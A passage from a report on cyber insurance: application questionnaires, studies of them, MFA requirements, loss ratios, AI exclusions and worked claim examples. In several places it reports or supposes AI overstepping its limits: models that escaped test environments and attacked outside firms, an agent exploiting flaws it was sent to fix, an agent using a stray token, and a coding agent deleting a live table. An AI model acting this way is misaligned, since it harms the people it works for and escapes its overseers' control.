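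The underwriter can then refuse the application. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes an airport that Allianz turned down for faults including weak backups and no multi-factor authentication for remote access. (The publisher, the Geneva Association, is a body of insurance chief executives.) The underwriter can also offer a lower coverage limit or accept on conditions, such as fixing a fault within 30 days. According to Trout and colleagues, good security can earn a discount of up to 25%, which would be worth up to $10,000 a year if the example firm's premium is $40,000.

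These questions come from forms that Adriko and Nurse studied:

| Subject | Question | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Are backups in a locked place that only authorised staff can enter? (Absolute Insurance Brokers, 2018) | How many people have authorisation |
| Detection | "Do you utilize Intrusion detection or prevention systems" (AIG, 2017) | Whether anybody reads the alerts |
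| Updates | Does the firm update critical systems at least monthly? (HSB, 2020) | Which systems count as critical |
| Backups | "Do you maintain daily offline back-ups of all critical data?" (CFC, 2020) | Whether anybody has tried to restore one |

Insurers typically ask whether a firm has a written incident response plan. The firm could truthfully answer yes even if nobody had opened the plan for three years.

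### What two studies of the forms found

Researchers have compared the forms with published security standards to see what insurers leave out. The first such study, from 2017, covered 24 British and American forms written between 2008 and 2016. It used ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, and the CIS controls, a list that puts the most urgent measures first. The researchers counted how many forms had a question about each control.

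Adriko and Nurse repeated the exercise with forms from 2016 to 2023, of which 29 were British, 26 American and 13 Australian. They checked the forms against ISO 27001, the Cybersecurity Framework of the American standards agency NIST, and Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with five basic controls. A form "partly" covered a section of ISO 27001 or the NIST framework if it had questions on some but not all of the section's categories.

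| Subject | 24 forms, 2008–2016 | 68 forms, 2016–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limits on who can read sensitive data were among the better-covered controls. One form mentioned administrator rights, but only for social media accounts. | 75% partly covered the ISO section and none fully. 60% had a question on the Cyber Essentials control for user access. |
| Logging and detection | No form had a question about logging the web addresses that staff visit. | 88% partly covered NIST's "Detect" function, and one form covered all of it. |
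| Incident response | 8 forms (33%) mentioned it. | 27 forms (40%) had a question on managing incidents. |

The standard behind the 75% for access control is low, since a single question about passwords could meet it. User access was also the least covered of the five Cyber Essentials controls. Firewalls were covered most, at 84%.

There is no separate figure for logging, because ISO 27001 puts it in a section on running systems. Almost all the forms (97%) covered part of that section, but a form that asked only about backups or antivirus software would also have counted. Some insurers asked whether applicants monitor user activity and protect their logs. None asked in any detail how detection worked, so the example firm could have answered yes with a detector that produces 100 false alerts a day.

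The biggest gap in the forms is response and recovery after an attack. Adriko and Nurse found that 96% of the forms had no question on NIST's "Recover" function, and more than 80% had none on "Respond". Insurers may leave these out because they provide response services themselves. They also have a reason to prefer controls that prevent the losses they pay for, and controls that work at once, because a policy lasts only a year. In the 2017 study, 23 of the 24 forms had a question about malicious software and 19 had one about backups, but none had one about keeping a list of the firm's devices and software, which comes first in the CIS controls.

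Both groups of researchers found their forms through web searches and could not see what underwriters asked by phone. The researchers also measured how closely the forms matched security standards, not how the forms affected losses. A short form with the right five questions might prevent more harm than a long one that follows ISO 27001 closely.

### How multi-factor authentication became a requirement

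For years, an insurer that insisted on multi-factor authentication risked losing the customer to a competitor that didn't. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, changed this. The criminals often get in with a stolen password for remote access or email, and multi-factor authentication stops many such attempts.

Ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices abruptly. Fewer insurers were competing for customers, so underwriters began to ask for multi-factor authentication on remote access, email and administrator accounts, and to refuse or restrict cover for applicants without it. Nearly all cyber insurers now require it, and Trout and colleagues list it among the minimum controls that insurers have come to agree on.

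They also argue that the surge would have been smaller if reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum standards sooner. That is plausible, although criminals who could no longer use stolen passwords might have turned to unpatched software. The control is still useful. Pain and Romanosky cite the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, which judged that the control could have prevented four of the six largest data breaches of 2024.

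The multi-factor authentication requirement is probably the best example of insurers changing what their customers do. It spread only after insurers had lost a great deal of money, which shows how slowly questionnaires can catch up with risks. It also covers people who sign in, not programs, so a firm can answer yes to every question about multi-factor authentication and still lose $82,000 through a stolen API key.

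### What a wrong answer can cost

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack on the company in May 2022, Travelers investigated and concluded that the company had used multi-factor authentication to protect its firewall but not its servers or other systems.

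In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The manufacturer agreed in August. Because the two sides settled, the court in *Travelers v. International Control Services* never ruled on whether the answers were false or how much they mattered. But the manufacturer was left without cover for the attack or anything else the policy would have insured.

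Suppose the example firm made the same mistake, lost $1.2 million to ransomware and then had its policy rescinded. It would typically get back its $40,000 premium but bear the whole loss. In Illinois, an insurer can rescind even over an honest misstatement if it materially affected the risk. For example, a finance manager filling in the form might ask IT whether the firm uses multi-factor authentication and hear "yes" from someone thinking only of remote access.

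English law is more lenient about honest mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insurer would have charged the firm more had it known the truth, it can reduce the payout in proportion. If it would have charged $60,000 instead of $40,000, it can pay two-thirds of a $1.2 million claim, or $800,000. If it would have refused to insure the firm, it can return the premium and pay nothing.

### Whether insured firms lose less

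Insurers' claims data suggest that some of the controls on the forms matter. Michael Daum, head of cyber claims at Allianz Commercial, says in Carrier Management (2025) that a ransomware attack that gets as far as data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times more than one the victim contains early. This supports asking about detection, though the attackers whom firms catch early may also be the less skilled ones. Pain and Romanosky report two other findings:

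- In over 80% of large claims at Allianz, the policyholder's own decisions significantly affected the size of the loss.
- Organisations that regularly test their incident response plans are significantly less likely to make a breach-related claim, according to a study by the broker Marsh.

The Marsh finding is awkward for insurers because incident response is among the subjects their forms cover least. But the finding is only a correlation, and a firm that tests its incident response plan every year probably does many other things well.

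Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Claims Severity Drops 50% as Threats Shifting to Smaller Targets* (2025) reports that the severity of Allianz's cyber claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025. Allianz credits its customers' better defences, but attackers were also turning to smaller firms with weaker protection. To the extent that this shift explains the drop, losses moved to other firms.

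#### The gap between insurers

If careful underwriting works, careful insurers should have lower loss ratios. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, which here includes some legal and investigation costs. Trout and colleagues used American regulators' data on the 20 largest cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market, and 29% better on average. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that disciplined underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

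The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the insurers were grouped by the same loss ratios being compared. If all 20 insurers were equally careful and their loss ratios varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best five would still average about 49 points lower than the worst five in a typical year. The wider gap in 2020 could also be explained by a few very large claims that fell by chance on a few insurers.

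The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had lower loss ratios every year. There is some sign of this. Trout and colleagues note that Corvus and Beazley, two specialists known for helping customers with security, also report low loss ratios. But price affects the ratio too. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays $60 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. If it raises its prices by half and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 40%, though no customer is safer. Trout and colleagues doubt that accurate pricing explains the whole gap, and they may well be right, but loss ratios alone can't show whether it does.

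#### The German survey

A comparison of insured firms with the wider economy avoids some of these problems. Trout and colleagues, citing Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), describe a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%.

The difference is large. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) also describes a widening gap between insured and uninsured companies. But Allianz sells cyber insurance, and firms that buy it may differ from those that don't in size, budget and attitude to risk. Their losses might have grown more slowly even if no insurer had been involved.

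### Better customers or better security

An insurer can reduce its claims by choosing safer customers or by making its customers safer. Only making customers safer reduces total harm, and the insurer may not be able to tell from its own figures which has happened.

Suppose 1,000 firms apply for cover. Of these, 600 have multi-factor authentication and a 2% chance of a ransomware attack each year. The other 400 lack it and have a 5% chance. If the insurer accepts everyone, it can expect 32 attacks a year. If it rejects the 400, it can expect 12 attacks among its 600 customers, a rate of 2%, but the rejected firms can still expect another 20. If the 400 instead install the control to get cover, and this lowers their risk to 2%, the insurer can expect 20 attacks among 1,000 customers. Its claim rate is again 2%, but the total across all 1,000 firms has fallen from 32 to 20.

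The evidence that insurers use questionnaire answers to select customers is stronger than the evidence that they improve customers' security. Pain and Romanosky summarise research by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used data from one of the largest insurance brokers on American firms between 2019 and 2022. Firms with past incidents or poor outside security scores were more likely to buy insurance. Among firms that wanted cover, answers to the broker's survey helped predict who got it. The outside scores did not, and they didn't noticeably affect the premium either. Insurers seemed to manage their exposure mainly by capping the cover, especially for large firms.

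Ning also looked for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, and found no sign that firms became riskier after buying insurance, though this doesn't show that they became safer.

Surveys come closer to showing a change in behaviour. In a Sophos survey, 76% of companies had invested more in their defences to apply for insurance. In a Delinea survey, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. However, Sophos and Delinea both sell security products, and a company can buy a product without being protected, as International Control Services did with multi-factor authentication.

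A cheaper policy alone is a weak incentive to improve security. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a firm that would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit. Few firms would make that trade. Minimum security requirements are a stronger incentive because a firm that ignores them may not get cover.

Scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance reduces harm, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is peculiar to insurance against crime: criminals may attack more often, or demand more, if they expect an insurer to pay the ransom. Competition is another. An insurer that wants to grow can drop its awkward questions and undercut its rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out the general condition. Insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the care that policyholders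 stop taking, and this depends on the type of risk, customer, insurer and market. Critics whom Trout cites also describe insurers encouraging box-ticking exercises that help policyholders avoid liability. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.)

Insurers demanded multi-factor authentication, a specific control that blocks a common attack, and its spread probably made many firms safer. Some firms would have installed it anyway after watching their competitors get hacked. Nobody seems to have established whether the form's other questions improve security or whether the firms that answer them well were already more secure.

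### Faults of the form

A firm fills in the form once a year. If the example firm renews in December and gives its developers a coding agent in February, its insurer may not find out for ten months.

Most questions allow only yes or no. Suppose 380 of the firm's 400 staff have multi-factor authentication, and the 20 who don't include two administrators. Either answer would mislead the underwriter, and the firm could lose its cover if it answered "yes". Adriko and Nurse found some questions too vague, such as whether a firm updates its software "regularly", and others too rigid. For example, a firm that installs updates every two weeks might answer no when asked whether it installs them monthly, although it updates more often than the insurer asks.

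Policyholders also answer the questions themselves, and they benefit from favourable answers. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer incorrectly, either because they misunderstood the question or because they misled the insurer on purpose. The underwriter usually learns which it was only after a claim, when it is too late to fix the fault.

Longer forms would solve some of these problems but create others. Every extra question makes it harder for a small firm to apply. Detailed answers are also useful to criminals. Adriko and Nurse cite a form from the British insurer RSA with questions about the make and model of the applicant's firewall and the version of its antivirus software. Hackers have attacked several insurers, including CNA and AXA, and could use stolen forms to choose which firms to attack next.

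### From yearly forms to continuous scanning

Some insurers now keep scanning a firm's internet-facing systems throughout the policy year. A program starts from the firm's web domain and finds the servers connected to it. It then looks for open ports (numbered entry points for connections from other computers), identifies the software behind them, and compares the versions with lists of known flaws. Security companies also run decoy servers and redirect traffic from malicious software, which can reveal infected machines inside a firm. Some also search criminal forums for stolen passwords.

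A scan takes minutes and does not depend on what the firm believes about its own security. It can also lead to a repair before anyone makes a claim. In March 2024, insurers warned policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and explained how to install the fix (Pain and Romanosky), which a yearly form could not have done.

Scores from outside scans may predict claims better than a firm's own answers do. But Pain and Romanosky caution that the companies selling the scores sometimes adjust them after an incident, which makes old scores look more accurate than they were when an underwriter would have needed them. Better prediction might also only help insurers choose safer clients. Trout and colleagues cite a report by the broker Gallagher Re that better risk selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios, but the firms that insurers turned away would be no safer.

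Customers don't always use the help that insurers offer. In a survey by the insurer QBE, almost a third of respondents did not know of any free risk services in their cyber policy. Other customers worry that what the insurer learns will raise their next premium.

An outside scan can't show internal details such as whether backups work, who has administrator rights or how long the firm keeps its logs. Some insurers have therefore made agreements with cloud companies, which already hold much of this information about their customers' settings. These agreements make small policies cheaper to write, but people still examine large or complicated firms more closely.

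A scan could find a self-hosted language model server that a firm has left open to the internet. Resellers of stolen access find such servers in much the same way. But a scan could not have found the token that PocketOS's agent used, because it was in a file on a user's machine. To learn about that kind of risk, an insurer still has to ask the firm or get permission to look inside its systems.

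## What cyber policies say about AI losses today

If the example firm answers the insurer's questions truthfully and receives its renewal policy, that policy may well not mention AI. If an agent then causes a loss, the firm and the insurer will have to argue over definitions written for human hackers and broken servers. Snape's *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage* quotes Jennifer Wilson, who handles cyber insurance at the broker WTW, as saying that brokers and clients are "relying on silent AI coverage" in cyber and technology policies.

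### Insurers that exclude, cover or take no position

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by Romanosky and Robinson of the American research institute RAND, examines these wordings. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), they read the policy forms that American insurers had filed with state regulators, along with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. They sorted insurers into three groups: those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them by name, and the largest group, which has taken no position. The same insurer can exclude AI from one kind of policy and not mention it in another.

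Romanosky and Robinson found the exclusions in the filings but inferred by elimination which insurers were silent on AI. This method is especially weak for cyber insurance because insurers in the "surplus lines" market generally don't have to file their wordings for approval. Snape cites an estimate that these insurers collect nearly two-thirds of American cyber premiums. Some insurers that look silent may therefore have endorsements that no regulator has on file. Still, Wilson's experience of negotiating changes insurer by insurer suggests that silence is common in the surplus lines market too.

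RAND also counted 713 public incidents involving generative AI, of which 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits over generative AI that it counted, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that deployers rarely appear in these figures. That is only slightly reassuring, because a firm whose agent deletes an order table has good reason to repair the damage without publicising it, which leaves insurers with very little data for pricing such losses.

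### Which policies the new wordings change

So far, most AI exclusions apply to general liability, errors-and-omissions (E&O) and directors-and-officers (D&O) insurance, not to cyber insurance. General liability insurance covers injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation. E&O covers customers' financial losses from a firm's faulty work or advice, and D&O covers claims against executives.

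| Wording | Policy it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Removes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products liability | Removes bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Removes claims over almost any use of AI |
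| Coalition's endorsement | Cyber | Adds AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |
| AXA XL's endorsement | Cyber | Adds poisoned training data, infringement of rights in training data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for firms that build their own AI applications |

Verisk's subsidiary ISO writes standard forms that appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. Its AI exclusions have been available since January 2026, but they are optional for insurers. RAND has no data on how many insurers use them. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know either when he spoke to Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The 80% figure therefore shows how far the exclusions could spread.

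The reach of these exclusions also depends on two phrases. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model "with the ability to create content or responses". A chat assistant clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a program that scores payments for fraud does, since a score might count as a response. The form for CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury "arising out of" such a system, and American courts often read those words as requiring only a loose causal connection. If the example firm published a model's false statement that a competitor had gone bankrupt, its general liability insurer could refuse the defamation claim, perhaps even if an employee had edited the text.

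Berkley's exclusion is much broader. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its main phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Insurance Journal reports that it also applies to a policyholder's AI procedures and to a failure to spot AI content from someone else. If an accountant used a chatbot to check one paragraph of bad advice, the insurer could dispute the whole claim.

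Coalition's March 2024 endorsement would help if an AI-related security failure let an intruder in, or if a cloned voice persuaded the finance team to pay a false invoice. According to Hinton, it is narrower than general cover for faulty AI output, so a buyer shouldn't assume that "AI endorsement" includes a chatbot's mistakes. Beazley added what it calls a clarifying endorsement to its cyber product in September. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) describes it as dealing with AI-related cyber attacks, which are different from errors by the policyholder's own AI agent.

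### Counting what insurers advertise

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations separately from public material, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion. In 969 combinations the product did not address the threat or the evidence was too thin. The other 461 divided as follows:

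| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

These figures don't mean that insurers would pay about half of AI losses. Fourteen of the 26 products were in the study because they offer AI cover, while standard cyber insurance, which far more firms buy, counted as only one. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they call the result an upper limit. For example, they coded Coalition's endorsement as covering 41 of the 55 threats, but RAND describes it as fairly narrow.

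No product expressly covered shadow AI, and several excluded it. Coverage was mostly unclear for attacks that run up a victim's AI bill, and for the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication that Meta's rule of two is meant to prevent. For this last risk, Leung and colleagues advise changing the agent's design before seeking insurance.

Cover also appears poorly matched to known incidents. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Seven covered model drift, a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes, for which the study found no incidents. Drift is gradual and rarely makes the news, so it may cause losses that public incident data misses. There isn't enough published claims data for any of the specialist AI products to show whether it does.

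### When nobody broke in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and attacked outside companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

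A company whose systems a model entered this way would have a fairly ordinary claim, because it had not authorised the entry. Its insurer might still object if the policy defined an attacker as a person or required malicious intent. The developer's claim would be less straightforward, because nobody broke into its systems and it had started the test itself. It might have to rely on a common clause in cyber liability policies that covers failure to stop malicious code from spreading to others.

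Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on interviews with eight executives, found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wordings after these disclosures. In its example, a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws, but the agent exploits one of them, moves through the network and exposes confidential data. Because the company deliberately gave the agent access, it may be unable to show that any access was unauthorised.

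The company could argue that its permission to repair flaws did not include exploiting them. Its insurer could reply that the agent's account was valid and that misusing access is different from lacking it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a criminal case, the U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of a police officer who searched a database he was entitled to use, but for an improper purpose. The case shows that the insurer's argument is serious, but it would not decide the claim, because an insurance policy has its own definitions and courts usually read unclear ones in the policyholder's favour.

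The agent's technical permissions could therefore affect the claim. If the agent had found a stray token and used it to enter a system that its own account could not reach, as PocketOS's agent did, the company could more easily argue that the access was unauthorised. The insurer would have a stronger argument that the access was authorised if somebody had given the agent an administrator account to save time.

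### Four losses under one policy

Policy wordings differ, so the example firm's policy is invented, using common terms. The firm pays a retention, which is the first $25,000 of each loss. The policy pays to restore data and replace lost income after a security failure or an employee's error, but not for income lost in the first ten hours. It also covers the cost of handling a leak of personal data. An extension pays up to $100,000 if a criminal runs up charges by using the firm's computer or phone systems. The firm has a separate E&O policy with the same retention.

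| Loss | Clause that might apply | Main dispute | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen API key and runs up $82,000 | Stolen services | Whose computers the thief used | $57,000 or nothing |
| A hidden instruction leaks 55 clients' details, and the response costs $90,000 | Leak of personal data | Whether the details count as personal data | $65,000 or nothing |
| The coding agent deletes the live order table, which costs $220,000 | Employee's error | Whether an agent's action is an employee's error | $115,000 or nothing |
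| A chatbot gives 300 customers a wrong warranty promise, at $800 each | None in the cyber policy | Whether the E&O policy applies, and how many claims there are | $215,000 from E&O, or nothing |

Insurers wrote the stolen-services clause for criminals who hijack a firm's phone lines or use its servers to produce cryptocurrency. A thief with a stolen API key uses the model provider's computers instead, and the firm receives only the bill. The insurer could therefore argue that the clause doesn't apply, though an endorsement naming LLMjacking would settle the question. Even then, the retention would exceed many such bills, and this policy would have paid nothing for the $6,000 theft or the $14,000 bill at the Brazilian tyre shop.

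The client leak has the best chance of payment, since many policies cover the disclosure of personal data without requiring a break-in. But the policy may define personal data as American breach-notification laws do, and these mostly cover items such as social security and bank account numbers. A list of names and work email addresses could fall outside that definition, although it would be personal data under the GDPR. If the firm relied on the clause for security failures, it would have to show that a hidden instruction counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. Leung and colleagues use this question as an example of contested wording, but they expect such attacks to still fall mainly under cyber policies.

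Suppose the deleted table stops orders for 20 hours, the firm loses $8,000 an hour, and the repair costs $60,000. The policy would pay for ten of the 20 hours ($80,000) and for the repair, less the retention. But the firm must show that a person made the error. If a developer approved the deletion on a confusing screen, the approval log would identify that person. If the agent acted alone, the firm might have to attribute the error to whoever gave it permission months earlier. A careless firm that let its agent run unsupervised could therefore find its claim harder to prove than a firm whose reviewer made a mistake. That result is probably sensible, though unintended.

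Insurers have already considered a similar chatbot loss. Global Reinsurance describes a scenario in which a customer-service chatbot makes incorrect warranty commitments without any breach or malicious activity, so the loss can fall outside the usual cyber and liability triggers. The scenario comes from a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re. According to *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026), Lockton Re worked on the report with Armilla, which sells AI insurance. Armilla therefore has a commercial interest in such gaps, but the example is fair because Air Canada's chatbot caused this kind of loss in *Moffatt*.

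The E&O policy might cover the loss, but the insurer could argue that a warranty promise is a contractual obligation, which such policies often exclude. If it does cover the loss and the 300 complaints count as one claim, the firm bears a single retention and recovers $215,000, but if they count as 300 claims of $800, each is below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If the policy included Berkley's exclusion, the insurer would have a strong argument for paying nothing however the complaints were counted.

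The firm can raise these disputes before it buys a policy. Wilson advises brokers to ask how an insurer expects its wording to apply to plausible claims. The firm could send its insurer descriptions of the four losses and ask for a written answer. An endorsement would be better, because an underwriter's email may not bind the claims department. The firm has some bargaining power, because American cyber-insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026.

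### Whether AI needs separate cover

Many large insurers think that cyber policies already cover most AI losses. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" in Claims Journal, and says that cyber policies still cover the losses if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* similarly treats AI as a multiplier of existing insured perils. The head of cyber at the insurer HSB argues in *You can’t really separate them* (Snape, 2026) that cyber policies should keep covering AI-powered attacks.

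This argument is convincing for attacks. A firm that loses its files to ransomware may never find out whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. If one policy covered attacks by humans and another covered attacks by AI, each insurer could argue that the other should pay while the firm waited. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has also warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

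That argument is much less convincing for an agent's own mistakes. Davis's statement is consistent with this, because it applies only when a conventional incident follows. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that agents create exposures that don't fit neatly into cyber, professional, product or D&O insurance. Trout and colleagues think the mixture of silent cover and growing exclusions is inadequate, and want insurers to offer explicit AI cover, with limits in the billions by 2030. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla, told Reuters that cyber policies "will absolutely" cover some losses from agents. He thinks the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials.

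Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. Armilla and AIUC, the AI insurer behind the report by Trout and colleagues, would gain from gaps in ordinary policies, while QBE and Chubb would like customers to believe that the policies they already own are adequate. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both would put an AI-written phishing email under cyber insurance. They differ mainly over losses like the deleted table and the chatbot's promise.

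Analysts also disagree about whether AI is insurable. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 finding by the Geneva Association that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and has difficulty meeting five more. Leung and colleagues applied six similar tests to individual threats and found that false answers from a model meet all six. Judging one threat at a time seems more useful, because nobody buys insurance against generative AI as a whole. For example, if one firm's model makes a false promise about a warranty, a similar error at another firm is no more likely unless both firms use the same faulty model.

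Insurers faced a similar problem after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which produced claims under policies that never mentioned cyber risk. Lloyd's then required insurers to include or exclude cyber risk clearly. According to Snape, no such market-wide rule exists for AI. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* points out that one would be harder to write, because AI output becomes part of a company's own advice, messages and hiring decisions. An insurer can usually tell whether ransomware caused a loss, but it may struggle to tell whether a model did if an employee rewrote half of the model's draft.

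### Many claims from one cause

Insurance works best when policyholders have their losses at different times. For example, an insurer with 1,000 customers that each pay $40,000 a year collects $40 million. If each customer has a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, the insurer expects 20 claims, or $20 million. If the claims are independent, a year with more than 35 claims will happen less than once in a thousand years, and even 35 claims would cost less than the premiums.

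Now suppose 300 of the customers depend on the same model provider, which goes down for several days. Each customer loses $900,000, as in the first section's example, for a total of $270 million. The insurer's sublimit of $250,000 per customer for supplier outages reduces its share to $75 million, which is still almost two years of premiums from all 1,000 customers.

RAND describes other ways losses could accumulate. One attack might work against many AI systems at once, as attacks on flaws in widely used software can now. A court might also rule that a widespread practice is unlawful, which Hinton calls a legal shock, and thousands of firms could then face claims over things they did years earlier. A sublimit for outages would not protect the insurer against either kind of loss.

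Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few model providers the only truly new insurance problem among the threats they studied. Hurricanes also cause losses for many policyholders at once, but insurers can measure a hurricane's strength and track its path. They can't do this for a model update that makes answers slightly worse, and each customer may notice the change on a different day. This makes it hard to create a catastrophe bond, which pays an insurer when an agreed event occurs. A bond triggered by a 24-hour outage would pay nothing if the provider stayed online but gave wrong answers for a month.

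No product in the study covered an insurer's accumulated losses from one provider. Leung and colleagues expect tighter sublimits and exclusions for provider failures before any shared fund or government guarantee. In an early sign of this, Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that parts of the industry are discussing targeted exclusions for events in which one model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Such an exclusion would keep the insurer solvent but leave the example firm with the whole $900,000 loss, compared with $650,000 under the present sublimit.

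The firm can reduce this loss itself by arranging a second model provider, if the second one works when needed. Prompts and tool definitions written for one model may give worse results with another, and the firm would also have to retest its sequence rules. It could start checking all of these by running the document assistant on the second provider's model for an afternoon.

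## A revised insurance checklist for language models

The example firm could renew its cyber policy without having to mention that it uses language models. The American insurer At-Bay does not mention AI in any of the 31 questions in the June edition of its *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), or in any of the 38 questions in its *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), which is for firms that sell technology. Its *Technology & Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026) has a tick-box for technology that addresses a need for AI-generated content. This would identify a firm that sells an image generator, but not one whose coding agent can delete a database.

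At-Bay's underwriters may still ask about AI by phone, and other insurers have begun to consider AI risk. Cowbell's *AI and Insurance* announces new rating factors for AI risk, including a system's autonomy. IT Brew (2025) quotes a Geneva Association report that found that insurers were still testing ways to examine applicants' use of generative AI.

### What insurers and standards bodies suggest

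QBE's *Understanding LLMjacking* (2025), a leaflet for the insurer's customers, is more specific. It recommends separate keys for development, testing and live use, spending caps, real-time alerts for spikes in usage, and a log that connects every API call with a user. It also advises customers to search their applications for keys written into the code, list the systems that depend on AI, and be able to revoke a stolen credential quickly. These measures are sensible, but the leaflet doesn't make them a condition of cover. QBE also recommends replacing keys every 30 to 90 days, which is much too slow to stop LLMjacking.

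Trout and colleagues propose a much wider set of questions. An underwriter would ask whether a system deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its task is. The underwriter would also ask about the system's permissions, version control, records of tests and near misses, and how often human reviewers override it.

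They suspect that some of the most useful questions are about the person in charge of AI risk, such as what powers that person has and whether they can explain the rule of two (Meta's limit on combining risky abilities in one agent). An underwriter could ask these questions in a minute by phone. But a manager at the example firm could explain the rule correctly while the firm's document assistant breaks it.

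A firm can also get certified. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents first released in 2025, is the most prescriptive on false answers of the four standards that Trout and colleagues compare. It calls for specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether sources support a response, and agents must pass outside tests. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention false answers. According to MCP Shield, a security site, a 2026 update to AIUC-1 added verifiable identities for agents and required monitoring of third-party access.

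AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards, with outside tests every quarter and certification every year, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the group behind the standard. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software-quality site, warns that the standard is a commercial initiative by one small company. The company, AIUC, sells AI insurance and employs three of the comparison's authors, including Trout, as they disclose. The certificate is too new for claims data to show whether certified firms lose less.

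The American standards agency NIST is working on a free alternative. It already publishes a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fix values that the catalogue leaves blank. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents, predictive systems and AI developers. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a September executive order told federal agencies to use for all AI.)

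As of October 20, 2026, NIST listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline, and the outline covers predictive systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Insurers therefore can't yet base their questions on a NIST overlay for agents. A finished overlay could also matter in lawsuits, because Trout and colleagues expect American courts to prefer NIST's guidance on AI to ISO's when judging whether a firm was careful.

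### The claim that ordinary controls don't help

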